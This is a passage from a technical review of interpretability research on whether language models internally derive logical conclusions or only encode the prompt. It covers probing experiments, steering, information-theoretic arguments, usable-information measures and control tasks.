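They tested this on 363 problems from a group that the model had failed. The model got 47 right without steering, and 63, 71 and 73 right under three steering settings. Steering made almost no difference on problems it had already solved. The researchers chose the settings using separate development problems, not the test results. Assuming the runs are independent, chance is unlikely to explain the two larger gains but could explain the smallest.

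The unsteered comparison rules out the possibility that the model would have solved these problems anyway if it had continued. The results on solved problems show that the gains weren't offset by new failures. Neither comparison shows that the direction of the push mattered, and the reported procedure doesn't include a push of the same size in a random direction.

Random changes can turn failed attempts into correct ones. In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a model failed all 16 tries at each of two maths problems. With random vectors injected into its input, it solved the first problem in one of 16 tries and the second in three of 16, apparently because it happened to start with a different approach. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied hidden states from written-out reasoning into runs where the model had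 to answer directly. When they replaced the copies that had produced a right answer with random vectors of the same size, the answer was still right 20.7% of the time.

A random control might not have weakened the result. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a steering effect of 9.1 percentage points for a learned direction and −0.8 for a random one, so the effect depended on the direction. There is also some reason to think that steering doesn't automatically produce gains like Zhong and colleagues'. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) could decode whether a very small model's arithmetic was on the right track, but steering along the directions they found didn't consistently improve its answers.

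Even if the direction matters, the push contains information that the model may not have had, because the researchers calculate it from the annotated proof, which specifies where each statement belongs. This information could help a model that had lost track of the problem, whether or not it had been building its own graph. A more revealing experiment would steer the model towards a different graph, with a different conclusion, and check whether it then argued for that conclusion.

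### Paths through a drawn tree

*H-Probes*, which Cutter Dawes, Aryan Sharma and colleagues published in May 2026, extends the case to a route-finding task. Each prompt contains a drawing of a binary tree with three or seven nodes, labelled with shuffled numbers. Every node above the bottom level has two branches. The model has to list the nodes on the shortest path from one node to another, and in half of the 1,000 problems it has to continue to a third node.

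The researchers read hidden states at the node numbers in the model's final answer and reduced them to their top ten principal components, the directions in which the states varied most. The distance probe is trained to find a projection B into five dimensions so that ‖Bx_i − Bx_j‖ matches the number of steps between nodes i and j in the tree. A separate linear probe predicts depth, defined here as distance from the root.

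Their best model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, found exactly the right path 88.5% of the time. Both probes did worse when the tree's nodes were shuffled, and they were more accurate when the model's answer was right. The probes had been trained on small trees and were also tested on trees with three or four levels below the root. Distance remained easy to decode in these larger trees, but decoded depth had a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 with true depth.

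Much of this has a simpler explanation. On a shortest path between two nodes, the tree distance between any two entries equals the number of places between them in the list. In the path 5, 0, 3, for example, the nodes 5 and 3 are two steps apart in the tree and two places apart in the answer. A probe could therefore predict distance from the position of each number, which language models encode anyway. When the model gives a wrong path, the number of places between two nodes may not match their tree distance, and the probe's predictions then get worse even if the model represents the tree just as well.

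Position would also explain the results on deeper trees. Counting places in a list works for a tree of any size, but a number's place in the list doesn't show how far it is from the root. The researchers instead suggest that a model can work out the distance between two nodes from their local relationship but needs a stable representation of the root to work out depth.

Comparing the probes with a predictor that uses only position would help decide between these accounts, but the researchers don't report this comparison. Shuffling the nodes rules out a probe that overfits, but it also breaks the match between position and distance. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) includes this kind of check for another property, the importance of a reasoning step, by comparing its probes with surface features such as the step's position and length.

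Some of the two-part routes double back and visit a node twice, and for these the position explanation predicts distance incorrectly. Dawes and colleagues show several such routes where the tree is still visible in the hidden states. However, they chose these examples for clarity, and two visits to the same node share a number, which could by itself make the hidden states similar.

### Deleting the tree from the hidden states

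*H-Probes* tested whether the model uses the tree by deleting the six directions its probes had found, five for distance and one for depth. It deleted them at layer 31 throughout each run, on problems the model had originally answered correctly, and accuracy fell sharply.

Deleting six random directions did less damage than deleting the probe's directions, which rules out the explanation that the model breaks whenever it loses any six dimensions. Deleting the six principal components of the hidden states across the model's whole written reasoning lowered accuracy by about as much as deleting the probe's directions. In the most demanding comparison, deleting the top six principal components at the node numbers did more damage than deleting the probe's directions.

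The last result matters because the probe searches only within the top ten of those components. The directions it picks are therefore among those that vary most at the node numbers, and deleting them could do damage for that reason. If they were special because they encode the tree, one might expect deleting them to do at least as much damage as deleting the top six components, which are chosen without regard to the tree. However, the researchers call this a very strong baseline, and those components may well contain the tree too.

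More importantly, deleting the tree can't show how the model uses it. Listing a path requires information about which nodes are connected, whether the model plans the whole route in advance or looks up one neighbour at a time, so the deletion would hurt both methods. In this task, the prompt supplies the tree, and the model has to compute the path.

### Maths problems and HiBench

The researchers had another language model judge which steps in the GSM8K solutions depended on which earlier ones. The correlations with the true values were lower than the tree task might suggest. They were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 0.26 and 0.52 in a chat model of the same size. Position may explain these correlations too, since later steps in a solution usually depend on earlier ones. The chat model wrote shorter solutions in which more steps followed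 directly from the one before, and depth was slightly easier to decode from its hidden states.

Deleting the directions made the models lose some of the answers they had originally got right. The figures below are the resulting drops, in percentage points:

| Deleted directions | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
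| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

The effect on the chat model is large, and random damage doesn't explain it. For the reasoning model, the results of deleting distance and deleting random directions differ by about ten answers out of 364. Deleting both depth and distance did slightly less harm than deleting distance alone, so differences of this size may not mean much. The researchers think the chat model's computation is more fragile, and they don't conclude that it represents the hierarchy better.

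HiBench is a collection of tasks about hierarchical structures. In one of them, the model has to find the common ancestor of two nodes, and it originally got 33 of 82 questions right. After the researchers deleted the probe's directions, only 17 of those 33 answers were still right, compared with 24 after a random deletion. But the model also correctly answered 16 of the 49 questions it had originally missed, so its overall accuracy didn't change. The random deletion corrected 11 of those 49 answers, a rescue rate of 22%. Zhong and colleagues report steering gains on a different task and with a different kind of change, but this result is another reason to want a random control for those gains.

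## The view that the input text already explains the recovery

A sceptic would argue that the prompt alone explains why the probes succeed. A model has to track the prompt's contents to predict text well, and anything that tracks those contents also determines the tree.

### Why hidden states can't add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this argument into a theorem. They were writing about grammatical labels and BERT, an early language model, but the proof works for any label. It uses mutual information, which measures how much a representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

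I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after learning R. Suppose a prompt is equally likely to be the one where Anne is red or the one where she is tall, and the label is whether it follows that she is smart. The uncertainty about the label is one bit. Reading the prompt removes all of it, so the prompt holds one bit of information about the label.

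The proof compares the hidden states with the prompt S:

1. A model computes its hidden states from the prompt by a fixed procedure, so R = f(S).
2. Anyone who has the prompt can run that procedure, so the hidden states can't reveal anything about the label that the prompt doesn't. Therefore I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)). This is the data-processing inequality.
3. Now assume that no two prompts produce the same hidden states. Then some function g turns the hidden states back into the prompt. Applying g is also processing, so I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; g(f(S))) = I(T; S).
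4. Each quantity is at least as large as the other, so they are equal.

In the example, the hidden states contain the full bit of information about the label if they differ between the two prompts by even one number, and none if they are identical.

Pimentel and colleagues called their result "cynical". By this measure, searching hidden states for syntax is pointless because the answer is known in advance. We would learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. The argument fits logic problems especially well because the facts and rules of a ProofWriter problem completely determine every label, whereas people can disagree about the grammar of an ambiguous sentence.

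Real probes extract much less information than a perfect probe would. When the researchers estimated how much information BERT's hidden states contain about parts of speech, the estimates for six of 11 languages were no higher than those for simple word vectors, and for most of those six they were lower. In theory, the hidden states can't contain less than the word vectors, because they also identify the word. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to the difficulty of training a good probe on limited data. A probe's score therefore depends both on how much information there is and on how easily the probe can learn to use it.

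### Language models preserve the whole prompt

The theorem gives equality only if different prompts always produce different hidden states, a property called injectivity. Pimentel and colleagues assumed injectivity, though there was some reason to doubt it because several operations inside a model can map different inputs to the same output. In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that models of the standard design are injective with probability one.

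Their proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and considers the distance between the final hidden states of their last tokens:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here θ stands for the model's weights and r for the hidden state. The operations in the model are all real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw lands on it with probability zero. h is not zero everywhere, because some weights keep the prompts apart, for instance by making the last token attend almost entirely to the first word that differs. Random starting weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one. Training preserves the separation because a step of gradient descent can't collapse a region with volume onto such a thin set. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result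 holds for all of them at once.

The model computes the last token's final hidden state from the hidden states at any earlier layer, so the full set of hidden states at each layer must also identify the prompt.

The proof treats hidden states as exact numbers, but computers round them. To see whether this matters, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts (about five billion pairs) in several models and found no two that were the same. Rounding the models' weights to four bits caused no collisions either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that rounding the hidden states themselves to eight bits caused no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, but rounding them to four bits caused a modest number, mostly in deeper layers.

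Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer. The first token's hidden state depends only on that token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one produces that state. It then repeats this for each later token in order. It exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the released code on 100 shorter prompts and again recovered every one.

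### The conclusion is decodable too

These results support the sceptic on one point. Because the proof tree is a function of the prompt, a powerful enough probe could recover it from any layer of an injective model, even one with random weights that has learned nothing.

But the same is true of "Anne is smart" and every other derived fact, because they are also functions of the prompt. Decoding a derived fact doesn't show that the model derived it. The theorem doesn't show that the model failed to derive it either, because a model that works out every conclusion holds exactly as much information about the prompt as one that works out none.

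The theorem also covers probes far more powerful than the ones researchers use. A probe could in principle reconstruct the prompt as SIPIT does and then apply the rules itself. The probes of Zhong and colleagues have a single list of weights and can do neither. The theorem doesn't explain why such simple probes succeed, so the sceptic must also explain what makes the tree easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues conceded that a model may make information easier to extract and urged researchers to define this more rigorously. Others have since done so with usable information, which includes only what a restricted family of probes can predict.

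Injectivity also changes the meaning of the random-weights baseline that Hou and colleagues used. If a random model preserves the whole prompt, LLaMA's higher score can't be due to its hidden states holding more information. It must reflect how accessible the information is. (Their probe read averaged attention weights, which the injectivity proof doesn't cover and which may well lose some of the prompt.)

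Interventions can run into a similar problem. In one common method, researchers propose an algorithm, look for a mapping between its steps and the model's hidden states, and swap the mapped parts between prompts. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the model implements it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that under fairly weak assumptions, including injectivity, this test can match any network to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. It also reports mappings that passed the test perfectly for language models with random weights, on a task those models can't do.

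The proof doesn't apply if researchers use only simple mappings, such as linear ones. It also doesn't undermine the main experiments in *A Implies B*, which replaced the activations of whole attention heads and needed no learned mapping.

### A reader that only matches words

A sceptic has to show that something short of a derivation could make the tree easy to decode. Consider a simple procedure, the matching reader, which answers "Is Anne smart?" as follows:

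1. Take the property in the question, "smart".
2. Find a rule with "smart" as its conclusion and mark it. This is "Kind people are smart".
3. Take that rule's condition, "kind", and find a rule with "kind" as its conclusion. Mark "Red people are kind".
4. Take "red". No rule has "red" as its conclusion, so stop.

The reader has marked both rules in the proof and skipped "Big people are quiet". Counting the steps gives the order of the rules. If the reader also marks whatever the prompt states about Anne, it has found all three premises of the proof tree. Yet it never checks that Anne is red, and it marks the same two rules when the prompt contains "Anne is tall" instead. It also never produces anything equivalent to "Anne is kind".

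How well this reader does depends on what the probe has to predict:

| Property to predict | What is enough to predict it | Starting fact needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two rules are linked | One match between a conclusion and a condition | No |
| Whether a rule belongs to the proof, given that there is one | A search back from the question | No |
| The order of the rules in a simple chain | The number of steps in that search | No |
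| Whether the conclusion is true | A search and a check of the starting fact | Yes |

Adjacency is just as easy to determine from the input text when the nodes are facts, as in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues. "Anne is red" and "Anne is kind" are neighbours if the theory contains a rule from "red" to "kind". Prompts without a proof would show whether a reader ignores the starting fact, but Hou and colleagues' sample had no such prompts.

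The reader would make other mistakes on more complicated problems. In the problem about whether Fiona is nice, one rule leads from being cold to being green and another from being nice to being green. The reader would mark both, although only the first belongs to the proof. This mistake wouldn't lower its score in Zhong and colleagues' main experiment, where they supply only the facts that belong to the proof.

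Depth is a harder test because the order of the facts in Fiona's proof depends on the starting fact that she is cold. The matching reader ignores that fact, and the main experiment leaves out the question the reader normally starts from.

A sceptic could instead propose a reader that works forwards from "cold" and follows a rule as soon as any of its conditions matches. This reader would place some conclusions too close to the start. Being nice requires being both green and red, but the reader would go straight from "green" to "nice" and place "nice" two steps from the start instead of five.

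A reader that waits until all of a rule's conditions are met would get the depths right. But it would start from a true fact, apply only rules whose conditions hold, and use each result to reach the next. That is effectively a derivation, even if the reader never attaches the results to Fiona. The sceptical explanation is therefore strongest for single links and simple chains, and weakest for the depth of facts in proofs where a rule has several conditions.

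### The search is a computation too

Even the simple matching reader does more than store the prompt. The prompt doesn't state that the rule about red people matters to whether Anne is smart, so a model that represents this has worked something out.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found that a very small model works much like the matching reader. They trained it to write the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a goal node, given the root, the goal and the tree's edges in shuffled order. It wrote exactly the right path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

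The model has six layers with one attention head each. The first layer copies the upper node of every edge to the token for the lower node. The model also copies the goal to the last token of the prompt. In each later layer, the head attends to the edge that leads down to the current node and copies that edge's upper node, which moves the search one level up the tree. The researchers call these "deduction heads". Six layers allow at most five such moves, so for longer paths the model also runs searches from other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces.

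To check this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with the same head's output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head only passes on the identity of that node, the swap should not hurt the model's performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model performed nearly as well as before.

The paper describes this as multi-step reasoning, which is fair because the task only requires following edges to find the path. In a logic problem, the same search would find the rules that lead to "smart" without establishing that Anne is red.

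A search can also produce the layer order that Hou, Zhong and their colleagues took as a sign of step-by-step reasoning. In Brinkmann's model, nodes further from the goal appear in later layers because each layer takes one step. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposes a faster method, in which every node's token stores the set of nodes within reach and each layer merges two such sets. This can double the reach at every layer, either forwards from the start or backwards from the goal. With either method, longer chains need more layers, whether or not the model represents any conclusion as true.

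Sceptics can hold a stricter or a looser position. The stricter one is that the model's hidden states encode only the prompt's words and their arrangement. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tested this hypothesis with a language model trained on computer programs. The looser position is that the model searches the premise graph but does not work out what follows from the premises. If a probe can recover which rules belong to a proof, and is too simple to do the search itself, its success is evidence against the stricter position but not the looser one.

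### Valid conclusions without logic

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that correct answers are weak evidence of reasoning in base models, even though a model that only matched words should sometimes draw the wrong conclusion. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. They produce plausible continuations, the paper argues, and any valid conclusion they write is a by-product. A wrong answer followed by an explanation of the error can also be a plausible continuation, for example, because textbooks contain worked examples of mistakes.

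They illustrate this with an imaginary model that has only two mechanisms, both of which researchers have found in real models. The first picks out the name that has appeared only once. The second finds an earlier occurrence of a word and copies what came after it. Suppose the prompt states that if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner, and that Ann did have lunch. "Sam" has appeared only once, so the first mechanism produces "Sam" and the second copies "made dinner", which gives a valid conclusion without using logic.

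If the second sentence says that Sam made dinner, the same two steps lead the model to conclude that Ann had lunch, which doesn't follow.

Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models with up to 32 billion parameters on 7,600 prompts of each kind. Most gave the predicted conclusion for most prompts of both kinds, whether or not it was valid. This is good evidence that a valid conclusion on the first kind of prompt doesn't show that a base model checked what logically follows.

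The experiment is weaker evidence for the copying mechanism, because the researchers looked only at the models' outputs, and a model that treated "if" as "if and only if" would give the same answers. One small Gemma model was an exception, giving the predicted conclusion much more often when it was valid. The researchers found that such exceptions often came from slips such as using the wrong tense or mixing up "had lunch" and "made dinner". But such slips should affect both sorts of prompt, so they don't obviously explain the difference.

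The position paper lists Hou and colleagues' work among the studies it criticises. Its argument has less force against Zhong and colleagues' main results, which come from a model with further training and don't depend on what the model writes. Chan and colleagues accept that researchers can reasonably test such models for correct reasoning, and they take no position on whether language models can "genuinely" reason.

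### The training objective doesn't settle the mechanism

The best reply to the position paper is that a training objective doesn't determine how a model meets it. Much of the text that models learn to predict consists of proofs, solved puzzles and careful arguments, and one way to predict the next line of a proof is to work out what follows. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it the "Redescription Fallacy" to conclude that a system can't model a cognitive capacity just because its operations can be described in humbler terms, such as next-token prediction. Chan and colleagues don't go that far, but their claim that valid conclusions are "purely coincidental" by-products needs evidence about the mechanism, which the training objective doesn't provide.

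*A Implies B* reports this kind of evidence from pretrained Mistral and Gemma models. One group of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B starts from the variable in the question and finds the rule that concludes with that variable, which is also the matching reader's first step. On average, the most prominent of these heads puts more than 85% of its attention on that conclusion. When the researchers swapped the order of the rules in the prompt, replacing the heads' representation of the rules had the strongest effect on the answer, as expected if the heads look up rules.

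A separate group of heads then attends to the stated facts, a step the matching reader leaves out. These heads had the strongest effect when the researchers swapped which facts were true and which were false. Chan and colleagues' two copying mechanisms can't account for this, because neither depends on whether a statement is true. So at least some base models take the starting facts into account, although the evidence covers only problems that need one rule. The researchers also gave the models four or six solved examples. Learning only the format of these examples, as Chan and colleagues warn a model may do, wouldn't explain why particular heads respond to the truth of the facts.

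Chan and colleagues also argue that findings about base models may not carry over to models with further training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much such training adds by comparing nine base models with versions trained to reason at length. For each pair, they found directions in the base model's hidden states that lead it to do things like check a result or backtrack, and used the trained version to decide when to apply them.

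On maths problems, steered base models closed about 76% of the accuracy gap with models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but only 11% of the gap with models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning thus seems to rely largely on abilities that the base model already has, which makes findings about base models harder to dismiss. But these abilities concern how a model writes out its reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a base model works out unwritten conclusions while it reads a prompt.

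## The view that a well-controlled probe measures the model's own work

According to a third view, hidden states can't contain more information about a proof than the prompt does, but a model can make that information easier to extract. That improvement is the model's own work, and a probe with the right controls can measure it. If this is correct, a successful probe can show that a model computed something beyond the text, even though the text alone determines the answer.

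### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else, the decrypted text is far more useful.

They therefore measure information relative to a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y after seeing a representation R is the average loss of the best predictor in the family:

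H_V(Y | R) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f[R](Y)]

Here f[R](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with predictors that see nothing:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing can increase it.

Four versions of the running example show how. The given fact is either "Anne is red" or "Anne is tall", the first rule is about either red people or tall people, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. All four combinations are equally likely.

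| Fact | First rule | Does it follow that Anne is smart? |
|---|---|---|
| Anne is red | Red people are kind | Yes |
| Anne is tall | Tall people are kind | Yes |
| Anne is red | Tall people are kind | No |
| Anne is tall | Red people are kind | No |

Suppose a linear probe receives the input embeddings of the two words that vary. These are the vectors a model looks up for each token before the first layer. The probe can only add a score for the word in the fact to a score for the word in the rule. Each word occurs equally often with "yes" and "no", so the best linear probe gives every prompt a probability of one half. This leaves one bit of uncertainty about the answer, so the embeddings hold no information about it that a linear probe can use.

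Now suppose one number in the hidden state at layer L is 1 when the two words match and 0 when they don't. A linear probe can read the answer from that number, so layer L has one bit of usable information. The prompt already contained that bit, but the model did the comparison that made it accessible.

However, the comparison need not be a derivation. A model that only detects the same word in two places would produce this number without representing anything equivalent to "Anne is kind". The extra bit is evidence that the model computed something beyond the text, but not that it derived a conclusion.

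The size of the gain also depends on the choice of probe family V. A probe with a hidden layer could compare the two words itself and would gain nothing from layer L. Xu and colleagues regard having to choose a family explicitly as an advantage, since it makes the assumption visible. A practical reason to favour linear probes is that attention heads also read hidden states through learned matrices, so later layers could readily use the information a linear probe can extract, although they may not.

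### Why the information theorem doesn't settle the question

Tiago Pimentel, who led the paper containing the theorem that hidden states add no information, later changed the framework behind it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) point out that mutual information assumes an observer who knows the true relationship between representation and label, but a real probe has to learn that relationship from a limited number of examples.

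They replace the all-knowing observer with an agent that has prior beliefs and updates them on a dataset d_N of N examples. The information it gets from R about a label T is

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

where each H_θ is the agent's average surprise at the true labels. By this measure, processing can add information. A representation can even do harm. When examples were very scarce, high-dimensional representations such as BERT's made the agent's predictions worse than a simple estimate from label frequencies.

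With unlimited examples, the measure converges to ordinary mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the true relationship. The theorem describes this limit, in which Pimentel and Cotterell see no point in using a trained model's representations. If the agent's beliefs can't include the true relationship, the measure converges to usable information instead. This happens with a linear probe on the embeddings of the four prompts, where more examples wouldn't help because no linear rule fits the labels.

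The theorem is still true, but it concerns mutual information, which probes don't measure. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) say in *Conditional probing* that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

### Giving the probe the input as well

Hewitt and colleagues explain that subtracting a probe's score on the input embeddings from its score on a layer can be a misleading measure of what the layer adds. For example, a word usually determines its own part of speech. A layer that recorded only the exceptions would score lower than the embeddings, even though it held exactly the information they lack.

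Their method, conditional probing, trains two probes. One receives the baseline B joined to the hidden state R, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros:

gain = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

If Perf is the negative of the average log loss, the gain estimates the conditional usable information:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

For the four prompts, B holds the embeddings of the two words and R is the hidden state at layer L. A linear probe on B alone leaves one bit of uncertainty and a probe on B and R together leaves none, so the gain is one bit. The gain would be the same even if layer L had discarded the words "red" and "tall", because B still contains them.

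Conditioning can change conclusions about where a model holds information. Hewitt and colleagues tested ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its embeddings. By simple subtraction, the first layer added 0.20 bits of information about a word's part of speech and the second added 0.16. Conditioning raised these figures to 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the second layer was almost as informative as the first. In the 12-layer model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part that the embeddings couldn't supply persisted much deeper into the model. Conditioning made no difference for named entities and sentiment.

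This matters for the proof graphs that Zhong and colleagues recovered from Qwen3-14B, which were easiest to decode around layer 22 and slightly harder in later layers. The model may have lost some of the graph by then, or only some of the words that help a probe find it. Conditional probing could help distinguish these possibilities.

The result depends on what goes into B. Suppose the probe reads only the last token of the prompt, a question mark. The embedding of that token is the same every time, so if B contains only that embedding, any word that attention copies there would count as a gain. B needs the words of all the premises, in order, to test whether a layer contains more than a record of the input. Even then, a linear probe can't match those words to each other, so the gain includes word matching as well as any derivation. An untrained network should go through the same procedure,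 because random layers can also make some combinations of words easier for a probe to read.

A stricter baseline would add the output of the matching reader, which marks the rules that lead to the conclusion without checking the starting fact. Any gain over this baseline would have to come from something other than that search. But if the reader were improved until it carried out the whole derivation, no layer could improve on the baseline. The gain can therefore be interpreted only relative to a stated rival explanation.

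### Floors and ceilings

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this into a scale. The floor is how well a declared set of simple inputs predicts the label, and the ceiling is how well the full input predicts it. A probe's score then becomes

U = (R²_probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where R² is the share of the label's variance that a predictor explains. Zero means that the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and 1 means that it extracts everything available.

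Garg tested the scale on small models trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. On a new kind of data, the model's share of the available range rose from 0.78 to 0.82, even though the probe's raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. Conditional probing without a ceiling would have misleadingly suggested that the model had lost information, because its gain roughly halved.

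The prompt in a ProofWriter problem fixes the answer, so the ceiling is always perfect and the interpretation of a probe's result depends on the floor. Garg used a floor calculated from the input text to re-examine four well-known claims about what language models represent: geography, the positions of pieces in Othello, whether statements are true, and users' demographic traits. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

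### What random labels can and can't test

Control tasks use random labels to address another worry, that the probe learns the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them.

On parts of speech, a linear probe was right 97.2% of the time with real labels and 71.2% with random ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer did about as well with real labels, at 97.3%, but it could memorise more of the random ones and scored 92.8% on them, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

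They also tested a task closer to recovering a proof tree, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The random version gave every word type a fixed rule that attached it to itself, to the first word or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on these arbitrary rules (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

Selectivity can also distinguish between probes with almost the same accuracy. Linear probes on an untrained network and on ELMo's second layer had part-of-speech accuracies of 96.3% and 96.6%, but selectivities of 20.6 and 31.4. This suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

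Pimentel and colleagues object to the method because a control task bears little resemblance to language. A word like "love" would always have the same label, instead of being sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

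A more basic problem for proof trees is that a probe can be highly selective even when the model has derived nothing. Suppose the hidden states store only the prompt's words and their arrangement, in a form that lets a simple probe detect which rules are linked. The probe will score well on the real links but poorly on random labels, which nothing in the words predicts. A model that had derived "Anne is kind" would give the same result. Random labels destroy the structure of the premise graph along with its meaning, so they can't test whether the hidden states contain only a record of the input. Testing this requires labels that keep the structure but change the meaning, as in an alternative-semantics control.

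Newer controls do preserve some structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for a LLaMA model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. A similar control would be useful for *H-Probes*, where a node's place in the written path could explain the decoded distances, although it would rule out only position and the probe could still be using other information in the text.

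### Finding the quantities a problem needs

The most detailed early evidence for hidden work came from maths problems. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on synthetic problems in which some quantities depend on others. In a simplified example where X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, finding Y requires X but not E. The training solutions contained only the necessary steps, and the models learned to leave out unnecessary ones almost every time.

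The researchers probed for whether a quantity is needed at the end of the question, before the model had written any of the solution. They added the quantity's name to the prompt between special markers and read the last layer's hidden state at the final marker. They trained a linear classifier on that hidden state, along with a small change to the embedding layer, and kept the model's weights otherwise fixed.

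On medium-sized problems, the probe was 99.8% accurate when the solution took 15 operations, the maximum in training, and 94.7% accurate when it took 23. When the researchers kept the problems but drew new questions about them, which changes the set of needed quantities, the probe was 93% to 96% accurate. Probes on the trained model generally did better than always guessing the most common label and better than the same probes on an untrained model.

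No single sentence states whether a quantity is needed. In the example, both E and Y depend on X, and the sentences about them look alike. To exclude E, the model has to trace what Y depends on, which includes X but not E. The real problems have many more quantities, and their sentences are in random order. The result is therefore strong evidence against the stricter sceptical position, that hidden states contain only the words and their arrangement.

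This evidence doesn't count against the looser position that a model searches the stated graph without working out what follows, because a model can mark X as needed without calculating that X is 5. Ye and colleagues did probe for the values of quantities, but they did so during the written solution, where the text already contained the calculated values. Those probes can't show that the model worked out a value before writing it.

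The probe's accuracy by layer is also consistent with a search. In a 20-layer model, tested at distances of one to eight steps from the question, probes on early layers identified needed quantities close to the question, while probes on deeper layers were more accurate and reached quantities further away. The researchers caution that a search doesn't need one layer per step, since one layer may carry out several steps. Brinkmann and colleagues found a similar order in a model that searched backwards through a tree.

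It is less certain when the search takes place. In a related test, before the model had seen any question, the researchers probed for whether one quantity depends on another. Always guessing "no" would be 83% accurate, but the probe was more than 98% accurate both when there was a dependency and when there wasn't. They concluded that the model works out all the dependencies in advance. But the probe adds the names of both quantities to the prompt, and the whole network then processes them, so the model could do the search then. The untrained network is a weak control for this possibility because it hasn't learned to follow links, so it lacks an ability that the change in the embeddings could redirect.

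The models' mistakes are better evidence that the probe reflects what the models normally do. On the new questions, the models sometimes calculated quantities they didn't need. For medium-sized problems, the probe correctly classified only 32% to 49% of these as unnecessary, far below its overall accuracy. A probe that had learned to do its own search would be unlikely to fail on the same quantities as the models, unless they were hard for both.

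These models were small and were given only synthetic problems. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, using MuseD, a set of multi-step deduction problems. Before the base model had written anything, the probe correctly distinguished true statements from false ones 92.4% of the time on the hardest problems and 100% of the time on the others. With an untrained model, it was right 51% to 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

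This is closer to a test of derivation, because the label is whether a statement is true rather than whether a premise is relevant. It is still incomplete, because the untrained model cannot be used to measure how much a trained search could achieve without deriving anything. In the multiple-choice version, probes on the untrained model also scored 35% to 57%, against 25% for guessing. Some answers were evidently predictable without anything the model had learned, although Zhang and colleagues describe the untrained scores as close to guessing overall.

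### When the control removes the answer

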